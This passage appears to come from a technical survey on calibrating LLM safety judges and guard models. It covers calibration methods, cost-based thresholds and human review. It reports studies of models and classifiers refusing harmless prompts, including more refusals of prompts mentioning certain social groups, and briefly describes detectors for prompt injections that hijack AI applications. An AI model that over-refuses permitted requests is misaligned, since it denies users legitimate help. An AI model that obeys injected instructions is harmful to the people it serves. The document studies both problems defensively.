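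*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), which combined the verdicts of several judges, found that isotonic regression memorised the calibration set when the combined scores took only a few distinct values. It describes Platt scaling as the most robust default. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that isotonic regression and a two-parameter curve similar to Platt scaling had nearly the same average error on new items. With 50 labels, the errors were 0.461 and 0.457 respectively, and with 200 they were 0.443 and 0.447. But the isotonic results varied more between random samples, by a factor of 1.6 with 50 labels and 2.7 with 200. An operator who labels only one sample therefore has reason to prefer the two-parameter curve.

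Proportional-odds regression extends the curve to human labels that are themselves ordinal. If Y is the level a human would give and x is the judge's score, then for each level k below the top,

log(P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)) = β × x − θ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that the human's level is above k. The slope β measures how strongly the judge's score predicts the human's, and θ_k sets how high the judge's score must be before the human's level is more likely than not to be above k.

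Suppose the policy counts a draft as harmful if a human would give it a 4 or 5, and the fitted values are β = 2 and θ_3 = 8. A judge's score of 3 then gives log-odds of 2 × 3 − 8 = −2, or a 12% probability of harm. A score of 4 gives 50% and a score of 5 gives 88%.

The name refers to the single slope, which means that each one-level increase in the judge's score multiplies the odds of passing each human boundary by the same factor, here about 7.4. Labels of 1 or 2 therefore help estimate the slope at the boundary between 3 and 4. A single slope is a poor assumption for a judge that separates harmless drafts from mild ones well but confuses serious and extreme ones. If humans label drafts only as harmful or harmless, there is one boundary and the method is the same as Platt scaling.

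### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a checker that already produces probabilities. It divides the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant, T, before softmax converts them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 3, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82, while 0.5 stays the same. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled drafts. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the checker's probability for the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

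Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not a general bias towards "unsafe". If a checker gives 0.6 to a group of drafts and only a tenth of them are harmful, no positive temperature T will bring that score below 0.5. Platt scaling can, because its intercept B shifts the whole curve.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a checker's verdicts into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct:

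ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. A checker that is 95% confident on average but right 75% of the time has an ECE of at least 20%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on 12 benchmarks. The models were generally overconfident, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) when classifying responses ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The error also depended on which model had written the response. On a set of attacks designed to get past safety training, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. A checker that is well calibrated on one generator's responses can therefore be poorly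 calibrated on another's.

Newer guards are still miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven test sets of prompts and responses, and found average ECEs between 8.8% and 25.8%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 had a similar ECE of 12.7%, but its log loss was more than 2.5 times the next highest, which suggests that it made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Its ECE ranged from 3.4% on one set of responses to 27.1% on another.

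The best-calibrated model in the comparison was the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". It converts that comparison into a probability as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common, so its probabilities of harm would be too high for a service where 1% of drafts are harmful.

In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), six general-purpose models were less well calibrated than four dedicated guards. Before any correction, the general-purpose models had an average ECE of 20.5%, compared with averages between 7.6% and 17.8% for the guards. The general-purpose models had an average confidence of 94% but were right only 74% of the time, on test sets with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. On items not used for fitting, temperature scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to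 between 3.5% and 5.1% for five of the models. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, still had an ECE of 11.8%. It flagged 85% of harmless items, a bias that temperature scaling cannot correct.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains from temperature scaling. It lowered average ECE on responses for eight of their nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised it for the guard that had been best calibrated. They fitted the temperature on one small set of prompts and applied it to other datasets, whereas *Safety-Flag* fitted it on one half of a collection and tested it on the other. An operator should therefore fit the temperature on labelled drafts from the service itself.

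Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank text. For responses, this raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards.

A low ECE doesn't make a checker useful. In the invented example, a checker that gave every draft a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell any two drafts apart. Large errors of opposite kinds can also cancel out in the average. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that *Safety-Flag* ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

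Calibration results also depend on where the labels come from. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to predict, from the first few words of a response, how likely the finished response was to be unsafe. It cut average expected calibration error (ECE) by 72% compared with the best alternative. But the labels came from generating 16 continuations of each opening and having another model judge them, so the result measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

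### Correcting a judge with few labels

Temperature scaling uses one parameter, which is too few to correct a judge that is consistently a level too lenient. At the other extreme, Dirichlet calibration lets the probability of each true level depend separately on every level's probability from the judge. That takes 30 parameters on a five-level scale, and a small calibration set cannot estimate them well. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, propose a correction with five parameters. It starts from the judge's probability for each level, q(y), and estimates the probability of each human level z:

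p(z) = ρ × Σ_y q(y) × G(z | s × y + d) + (1 − ρ) × π(z).

The *temperature* softens the judge's probabilities before they enter the formula as q(y). The *offset*, d, moves every level up or down to correct for scores that are consistently too low or too high. The *gain*, s, stretches the scale if the judge's scores are too close together and shrinks it if they are too far apart. G is a bell-shaped curve that spreads probability over the levels near the corrected position, and the *concentration*, κ, sets how narrow the curve is. The *strength*, ρ, sets how much weight the judge's scores get relative to π(z), the overall frequency of each human level.

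Suppose a judge is certain that a draft belongs at level 3 but is usually half a level too lenient. With d = 0.5, s = 1, κ = 1 and ρ = 1, the corrected position is 3.5. Levels 3 and 4 each have a probability of 44%, levels 2 and 5 each have 6%, and level 1 has a probability near zero. If levels 4 and 5 count as harmful, the probability of harm is 50%.

A simpler correction would drop the offset and mix the judge's probabilities with the overall frequencies. Here it could never give level 4 a probability above its overall frequency, because the judge put no probability on that level. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show why a single measure of reliability cannot correct an error in one direction.

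With few labels, many sets of parameter values fit the data about equally well, so CORDIAL averages its predictions over 300 plausible sets. It then combines several versions of the correction with temperature scaling, proportional-odds regression and one other standard method, giving more weight to those that predict held-out labels best.

Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL with four language models on Amazon reviews from three product categories and on transcripts of video clips. The true label was the reviewer's star rating for the reviews and a human rating of sentiment for the transcripts. With 5 to 100 labels, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings. The table shows log losses for the study's main model on two of the four datasets.

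| Method | Music reviews, 20 labels | Music reviews, 200 labels | Sentiment, 20 labels | Sentiment, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.34 | 1.34 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Proportional-odds regression | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.02 | 1.22 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from making any correction at all, and part of CORDIAL's lead comes from combining methods. The same combination without the five-parameter correction scored 0.52 on the music reviews with 20 labels, so the five-parameter correction accounts for about 0.05. CORDIAL with 20 labels did as well as that combination with 28 to 54 labels.

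The advantage disappears as labels accumulate. Dirichlet calibration took a clear lead at 500 labels on two datasets, 1,000 on another and 2,000 on the last. Wang and colleagues estimate the crossover as

n* = (d_u − d_s) / (2δ),

where d_u and d_s are the numbers of parameters in the larger and smaller methods, and δ is how much lower the larger method's log loss would be with unlimited labels. For the music reviews, (30 − 5) / (2 × 0.018) gives about 700, compared with an observed 1,000.

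None of these datasets contained safety ratings, and harmful drafts are much rarer than bad reviews. In the invented example, a random sample of 20 drafts has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones, and no method can learn from such a sample which scores harmful drafts receive. An operator would have to label extra drafts at the high levels and then correct for over-representing them. Like the probability-weighted mean, CORDIAL needs an interface that returns the judge's probability for every level.

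### Matching the overall distribution

Quantile matching adjusts a judge's scores so that, over many items, each level appears about as often as it does in human ratings. It replaces the judge's score j with

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the lowest human level at or below which at least that share of human ratings falls. If a harsh judge gives 70% of drafts a 1 or 2, and humans give 70% a 1, the judge's 2 becomes a 1.

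Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version that updates as each human rating arrives. They used four judges and five datasets with five-level ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Their method ranked first overall among 17. It cut the typical gap between the judge's score and the human's by 31% and brought the two score distributions 28% closer. No method worked well on one of the datasets, BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each item. The median rank correlation between the judges and humans was 0.494 before and after calibration, so the methods corrected how the judges used the scale but not how they ranked items.

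Quantile matching alone does not give the probability of harm at each score level. Suppose a judge and a human each score the same 1,000 drafts, and each gives a 5 to ten of them. Quantile matching maps the judge's 5 to a human 5 because it uses only how often each level occurs, not which drafts received it. But the chance that a draft the judge scored 5 also got a 5 from the human is 100% if they chose the same ten drafts, and 10% if they agreed on only one. Setting a threshold based on costs requires distinguishing these two cases.

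Predicting the average human rating is not enough either. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) studied 33 judge set-ups that rated AI responses to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant acceptable. People with experience in the relevant occupation accepted 61.1% of the responses. All 33 set-ups ranked responses better than chance, but the share each accepted ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

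Lyu and Thompson then used isotonic regression to predict the human rating from each judge's score. This removed almost all of the average bias, but the share of predictions at 7 or above was still typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Predicted ratings cluster around the average, so they cross a cut-off less often than real ratings do. For example, if half the raters give a response a 5 and half give it an 8, the average is 6.5, which is below the cut-off even though half the raters would accept the response. Directly estimating the probability of a rating of 7 or more reduced the error to at most 0.1 percentage points.

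A constant estimate that ignored the judge estimated the overall share about as accurately, so this accuracy doesn't show that the judge could distinguish good responses from bad ones. Similarly, predicting the right number of harmful drafts each day doesn't show that a safety filter can identify which drafts are harmful.

### What recalibration can change

A recalibration is monotone if a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated one. Isotonic regression, quantile matching and Platt scaling with a positive slope A are all monotone. If a harmless draft scores 4 and a harmful one scores 3, a monotone recalibration can tie them but cannot rank the harmful draft higher. A monotone recalibration that keeps the levels distinct therefore leaves AUROC unchanged.

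Merging levels can change AUROC slightly, because AUROC counts a tied pair as half correct. If isotonic regression merged levels 4 and 5 in the invented example, AUROC would fall from 0.989 to 0.988. This small drop understates the loss to the operator, who could no longer withhold only the drafts at level 5. Merging levels that really are in the wrong order can raise AUROC a little.

Like renaming the levels, recalibration does not change which drafts the pipeline releases if the operator converts the threshold to match, so that t=3 becomes t=9.2%. If the operator leaves the threshold unchanged, decisions can change. For example, temperature scaling with T = 3 lowers a checker's score of 0.97 to 0.76, so a threshold of 0.8 would now release that draft. A threshold of 0.5 would release the same drafts as before, because temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5. In *Evaluating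 Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic regression raised the marks that a strict panel of language models had given to diagnoses but preserved their order, so more diagnoses could reach any fixed pass mark.

Calibration matters most when the operator uses the probabilities to choose the threshold. Suppose an operator wants to withhold any draft with at least a 30% chance of harm. If they read the invented checker's levels as fifths, so that level 2 meant 40%, they would set t=1 and withhold 10% of harmless drafts. Using the calibrated probabilities, they would set t=3, which withholds 0.5% of harmless drafts but releases 20% of harmful ones.

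Applying temperature scaling to a judge's probabilities for several levels can change the order in which drafts are ranked by risk. Suppose one draft has probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0 for levels 3, 4 and 5, and another has 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175. The first draft has the higher combined probability of levels 4 and 5, at 0.40 compared with 0.35. With T = 2, these combined probabilities become 0.45 and 0.51, so the second draft looks riskier. Whether the new order is better depends on the judge, so the operator should check AUROC again on labelled drafts.

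Using information beyond the raw score can also improve the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan found that judges often give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality, and that accounting for length made the ranking more accurate. Two responses with the same raw score can then get different calibrated scores if their lengths differ. An operator could also calibrate each language or topic separately. This could correct for a judge that scores some topics more harshly than others, but each group would need enough labelled drafts of its own.

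## Weighing refusals against harms

Once an operator knows how often drafts at each risk score are harmful, they must still judge how bad it is to release a harmful draft compared with withholding a harmless one. A short formula converts that judgement into a threshold. Some operators prefer to set a limit on one kind of error, and they can use the same formula to work out what that limit assumes about the relative severity of the two errors.

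### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a draft is harmful, H the cost of releasing a harmful draft and R the cost of withholding a harmless one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the draft then has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Withholding is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to

p > R / (R + H).

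Only the ratio of H to R matters, so R can be set to 1. If H is then 100, releasing one harmful draft is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones, and the cut-off is 1/101, or 0.99%. In the invented example, 0.5% of level 2 drafts and 9.2% of level 3 drafts are harmful. The cut-off falls between these rates, so the operator should set t = 2. Adding up the losses over a day's traffic gives the same answer.

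| t | Harmful drafts released | Cost at 100 each | Harmless drafts withheld | Cost at 1 each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 10,900 |
| 2 | 50 | 5,000 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 6,980 |
| 3 | 200 | 20,000 | 495 | 495 | 20,495 |
| 4 | 500 | 50,000 | 99 | 99 | 50,099 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

R has to include all the consequences of withholding a harmless draft. If the user quickly gets an acceptable new draft, R is small. At R = 0.2, the cut-off would fall to 0.2%, and the operator should withhold level 2 drafts as well.

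The same formula applies wherever some errors are worse than others. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it for security alerts, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to choose between offering a donated kidney in the usual order and taking it out of sequence. The kidney study fixed seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. An operator whose colleagues disagree about how bad each error is could do the same and see whether the disagreement changes the threshold.

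Designers can easily count the same penalty twice. The security-alert framework's threshold already reflects the penalty for a miss, but the framework also escalates uncertain alerts slightly below the threshold to reduce misses further. This extra rule makes a miss count for more than the stated penalty.

Telling a judge how bad each error is can cause a similar problem. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) compared the probabilities that four AI code reviewers gave when the prompt described the two errors as equally bad and when it described one as ten times worse. With the threshold set for the tenfold difference in both cases, all four reviewers made worse decisions when the prompt had mentioned that difference, probably because they had already adjusted their probabilities for it. Even the better probabilities produced a poor approval policy, since no reviewer accepted more than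 2.25% of the code and the one that accepted none had the lowest loss. Still, the comparison supports asking the judge only for a probability and using the threshold to account for how bad each error is.

### Running the rule backwards

An operator's choice of threshold implies a range for H/R, which is how many times worse a released harm is than a wrongful refusal. In the invented example, level 2 holds 7,920 harmless drafts and 40 harmful ones, or 198 harmless drafts for each harmful one. Releasing that level makes sense only if a released harm is at most 198 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Level 3 has 9.9 harmless drafts for each harmful one, so withholding it makes sense only if a released harm is at least 9.9 times as bad. An operator who sets t=2 is therefore acting as if H/R lies between 9.9 and 198.

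| Setting | Values of H/R for which it is cheapest |
|---|---|
| Withhold everything | Above 8,910 |
| t=1 | 198 to 8,910 |
| t=2 | 9.9 to 198 |
| t=3 | 1.3 to 9.9 |
| t=4 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Release everything | Below 0.2 |

The ranges are wide because the scale has few levels. One advantage is that two colleagues, one who estimates H/R at 20 and one at 150, can agree on t=2 without resolving that difference.

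Choosing a threshold by a standard performance measure also implies a judgement about how bad one error is relative to the other. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that maximising accuracy with calibrated probabilities means setting the threshold at 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. In the invented example, accuracy is highest at t=4, where it reaches 99.4% but half of all harmful drafts are released. F1, which combines recall with the share of withheld drafts that are harmful, is highest at t=3. Youden's J, the share of harmful drafts withheld minus the false-alarm rate, is highest at t=2. J gives the two rates equal weight, so at 1% prevalence one released harm counts as much as 99 wrongful refusals.

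Published results allow the same calculation. At the rates Cognetti and Krishnamachari found for their pipeline's check on answers, a service that receives 1,000 harmful prompts and 99,000 harmless ones a day would answer about 10 fewer harmful prompts and refuse 2,376 more harmless ones. The check would be worth having only if H/R were above about 244. The study's harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set written to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals and the break-even point is probably lower.

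### Harms and refusals of different sizes

A single value of H treats an insult and working instructions for a weapon as equally bad. To separate them, an operator can give each kind of harm, k, its own cost H_k and probability p_k, and withhold a draft when

Σ p_k × H_k > (1 − p) × R,

where p is the total probability of any harm. Suppose that one of the 40 harmful drafts at level 2 would cost 10,000 and the other 39 would cost 100 each. Releasing level 2 would then cost 13,900, against 7,920 for withholding it, and the best threshold would fall to 1. One draft in 7,960 has changed the answer, and a labelled sample of a few hundred would almost certainly not contain it. When grave harms are this rare, the operator's assumption about their frequency can matter more than the data.

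A filter that scores each category separately, as Azure's does, allows a simpler approach, because each category can have its own H and its own threshold. With R = 1, the threshold is 4.8% for insults if H is 20, and 0.1% for weapons instructions if H is 1,000.

Some refusals also do more harm than others. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that when a language model runs a multi-step protein-design process, a refusal at any step ends the whole process. If such a refusal did five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the cut-off would rise from 0.99% to 4.8%. On the invented five-level scale, t would stay at 2, because no level has a probability between the two cut-offs.

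### Sending some drafts to a person

Human review gives the operator a third option. Suppose that reviewers are always right and that a review counts as a loss of 0.6, where a wrongful refusal counts as 1 and a released harmful output counts as 100. If p is the probability that an output is harmful, review has a lower expected loss than release when 100 × p is more than 0.6, so when p is above 0.6%. It has a lower expected loss than withholding when 1 − p is more than 0.6, so when p is below 40%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that, with calibrated scores and error-free review, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to release below the lower threshold, withhold above the upper one, and review in between. For a review loss of c, a harm loss of H and a refusal loss of R, the two thresholds are c/H and 1 − c/R.

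| Level | Expected cost of releasing a draft | Of withholding it | Of reviewing it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Release |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 | Release |
| 3 | 9.17 | 0.91 | 0.60 | Review |
| 4 | 43.10 | 0.57 | 0.60 | Withhold |
| 5 | 83.47 | 0.17 | 0.60 | Withhold |

The pipeline sends level 3 drafts to review and withholds levels 4 and 5. Reviewing the 1,635 level 3 drafts a day costs 981, while withholding them all would cost 1,485, so review lowers the total daily cost from 6,980 to 6,476.

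If the loss from a review were greater than R × H / (R + H), which is 0.99 here, review would never be the choice with the lowest expected loss. When the two errors carry equal losses, that limit is half the loss from one error, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when an AI content moderator should hand a case to a person, set the loss from a review at 0.64 of the loss from an error and also tried ratios from 0.4 to 0.9. Because 0.64 is above one half, a system with calibrated probabilities and a yes-or-no decision would do better never to ask for review at that ratio.

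Real reviewers make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of those mistakes, so that reviewing a draft costs

c + e × (p × H + (1 − p) × R),

where e is the reviewer's error rate, the same for harmful and harmless drafts. At level 3 this comes to 0.6 + 10.08 × e, which exceeds the 0.91 cost of withholding once e passes 3%. A reviewer who gets one draft in 20 wrong would therefore be a worse choice than withholding the whole level, mainly because some of the mistakes would release harmful drafts.

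*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer can matter. The researchers tested systems that look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI application. In each system, one of three fast detectors allowed or blocked the clear cases and sent uncertain ones to GPT-5.5 for review. The researchers had set GPT-5.5's threshold so that it missed no attacks in the calibration data, but it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in that data. Reducing the whole system's miss rate to 1% required each detector to send more than 91% of inputs to GPT-5.5, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

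### Minimising cost or capping errors

An operator can minimise total cost, cap the false-alarm rate and accept the resulting misses, or cap the miss rate and accept the resulting false alarms. In the invented example, these three aims give three different thresholds.

| Aim | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost ratio H/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total cost | 2 | 5% | 2% | 100, by assumption |
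| False-alarm rate of at most 1% | 3 | 20% | 0.5% | 1.3 to 9.9, implied |
| Miss rate of at most 1% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 198 to 8,910, implied |

Minimising expected loss makes the value judgement explicit, so others can challenge it. The resulting threshold also changes with the prevalence of harmful drafts. If only 0.05% of drafts were harmful, the same loss values would give t=3, because each harmful draft at level 3 would come with about 200 harmless ones. A threshold set by capping either error rate would stay the same. However, minimising expected loss requires calibrated probabilities and a value for H/R that nobody has measured.

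A cap on false alarms suits a product team, because users notice refusals and there are enough harmless drafts to measure the false-alarm rate well. Anthropic, for example, has used a refusal target of 0.1%. But the cap does not limit how many harmful drafts are released. In the invented example, tightening it from 2% to 1% quadruples that number, from 50 a day to 200. A threshold that meets the cap on one sample can also exceed it on another, so the operator needs some proof that the cap will hold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their thresholds to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts, but their pipeline refused 14% of the harmless prompts they had held back for testing.

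A cap on misses suits harms that an operator has a duty to prevent whatever the inconvenience, such as sexual content involving children, but it can lead to a much higher total cost than other policies. Lan and colleagues assigned illustrative costs of 100 to a missed attack, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. Meeting the 1% cap then cost about 1.35 to 1.39 per input, whereas blocking every input would have cost 0.12, because 88% of the inputs were attacks. No real service has such traffic. A cap on the miss rate also does not limit the total amount of harm, which grows with the number of harmful drafts. At a miss rate of 1%, 1,000 harmful drafts lead to 10 releases, and 100,000 lead to 1,000.

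An operator can set several limits at once. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for a Python library, uses simulated scores from a judge that looks for made-up claims in answers. It requires that at least 85% of the answers the judge passes are sound, that at least 80% of those it flags are unsound, and that at most 20% go to human review. It then picks the qualifying pair of thresholds that sends the fewest answers to review. Half of the answers in that example are unsound, but in the invented chat service 99% of drafts are harmless, so an operator there could meet the 85% requirement by releasing everything.

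The case for a miss cap is strongest for catastrophic harms. Many people would say that no number of spared refusals could justify helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* takes a similar view of clinical tools and child safety, where "a single miss can be unacceptable". The usual reply is that any finite threshold implies that some number of refusals would outweigh a released harm. Even at t=1, the invented service releases 10 harmful drafts a day to avoid refusing 89,100 harmless ones, which makes sense only if a released harm is no worse than 8,910 refusals. An operator who believed that no number of refusals could outweigh a released harm would have to withhold everything.

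The arithmetic of that reply is right, but it doesn't tell the operator how many refusals to accept to prevent one harm. The number that a cap implies is also only as reliable as the estimated probability of harm at each risk-score level, and nobody has a good estimate for the rarest catastrophes. An operator can partly meet the objection by withholding every draft on a narrow topic, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and accepting the refusals there. For all other topics, it makes sense to calculate the number that a proposed cap implies and ask whether anyone would defend it.

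### Who gets refused

Studies of refusals count errors but don't measure how much each one harms the user, so they can help set R but can't determine it alone. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the results of sending 7,664 benchmark prompts to six commercial models in August 2026. No model wrote refusals to more than 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts.

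Jordan also separated the model's own refusals from blocks by its provider's classifier. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model refused another 790. The benchmarks label 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless, which is about 9% of all their harmless prompts. The classifiers around the other models blocked far fewer prompts or none. Retraining Opus 5 to refuse less would therefore leave the classifier's blocks, half of the total, in place. All these prompts are designed to test the boundary, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

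Refusals hinder biologists, among others. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three, which differed only in whether the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or similarly restricted agent. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of those refusals may be justified, since only a third of the prompts involved harmless proteins.

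Youden's J, which is higher when a model refuses dangerous prompts and answers harmless ones, gave a different ranking. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but was seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dangerous requests. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves, so they have an interest in the result.

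Models also refuse harmless prompts more often when they mention certain social groups. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

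Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well. The clearest case is Airavata, an Indian model that complied with 9% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 7B complied most often with prompts about other groups, and even then less than 1% of the time, so the evidence for a general pattern is weaker.

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 41% and complied with 12%. Switching to a better model can therefore reduce both errors, which moving a threshold cannot do. The refusal figures are more reliable than the harm figures, because two judge models' estimates of each model's rates had a correlation of 0.99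 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful help.

### What guard models catch and what they block

Dedicated guard models tend to block harmless content less often than general-purpose models do, but some miss a lot of harmful content. In Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, all four guards had false-alarm rates below the general-purpose average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

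Hu ranks moderators by expected cost per item,

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is prevalence and λ is H/R. With equal error costs and harmful content at 5% or less, the cheapest of the general-purpose models is OLMo 2 7B, which rarely flags anything. But this comparison leaves out the option of having no moderator. At 1% prevalence and λ = 1, OLMo costs about 0.10 per item, and releasing everything would cost 0.01. At λ = 100, releasing everything would cost 1.00 and the best of the models, Qwen 2.5 32B, about 0.27. An operator should therefore compare any checker with releasing everything and withholding everything, as well as with other checkers.

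A guard that judges requests will block many that the generator would have handled safely. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) compared several guards on a model that answers questions about images. Their own guard, OutGuard, predicts from the model's internal state whether the upcoming response will be harmful.

| Guard | What it judges | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses blocked |
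|---|---|---|---|
| QGuard | Request | 0% | 100% |
| LoD | Request | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| HiddenDetector | Request | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| ProGuard | Finished response | 18.7% | 64.8% |
| LoD, retrained to predict harmful responses | Coming response | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | Coming response | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Retraining LoD to predict harmful responses removed most of its false alarms, so much of OutGuard's advantage probably comes from what it predicts rather than from its design. ProGuard's results show that examining the response is not enough on its own. The last column also overstates the burden on users, because Li and Zhan treat the model's own refusals as safe responses. Blocking one therefore counts as an error, though the user gets a refusal either way. Even OutGuard blocked 58% of harmless XSTest prompts paired with images.

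Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It gave each guard 7,232 prompts and no responses, so the results may not apply to a checker that scores drafts. It advises operators to favor whichever error matters less for their product, flagging harmless prompts or missing harmful ones, and plots the two separately. However, its headline ranking uses average F1, which implies a particular weighting of the two errors, so an operator who weights them differently might rank the guards in another order.

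### Tuning the settings automatically

Software can search for good settings, but someone still has to define "good". Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, put four optional safety instructions and a harm classifier around Mistral 7B, an open-weight generator. With three filter settings, this gave 48 combinations. An optimisation program called Optuna looked for the combination with the lowest value of

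0.4 × malware rate + 0.4 × jailbreak rate + 0.1 × benign rate + 0.1 × latency.

The malware and jailbreak rates are the shares of each kind of attack that got a harmful response. Optuna tried 24 combinations on 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on 50 prompts of each type. The best of the five roughly matched the best result from a full search of all 48 combinations, and finding it took about an eighth of the time.

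Abdulkadir picked the weights by hand, and the number of wrongful refusals they treat as equal to one successful attack depends on how common attacks are. If the benign rate were a true false-alarm rate and attacks were split evenly between the two types, the weights would make one successful attack as bad as eight wrongful refusals when half of all traffic is attacks, and as bad as 792 when 1% is.

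The benign rate is the share of harmless prompts whose final response the classifier flags as harmful, not a false-alarm rate. Replacing an answer with a refusal tends to lower it, so the formula does not directly penalise refusing harmless requests, and a pipeline that refused everything might score very well. The same classifier filters the responses and grades the results, so it neither blocks nor counts any harm it cannot detect.

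The filter settings have misleading names. "Mild" blocks a response when the classifier's probability of harm reaches 0.5, and "strict" blocks it only at 0.8, so "strict" is more lenient. Without safety instructions, the malware rate was still lower under "strict" (38%) than under "mild" (44%). That is a difference of three prompts out of 50, and the generator's answers varied from run to run, so it is probably due to chance.

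Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their pipeline by trying input and output thresholds in steps of 0.01. The best combination cut the number of harmful prompts that got an answer from 40 to 27 out of 720, with no more refusals of harmless prompts and about a third as many answers to check. Much of that gain was possible without checking answers. A well-chosen threshold on prompts alone let through 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.8% for the best combination, with both refusing 4% of harmless ones. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two approaches performed equally well.

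## What a labelled sample can guarantee

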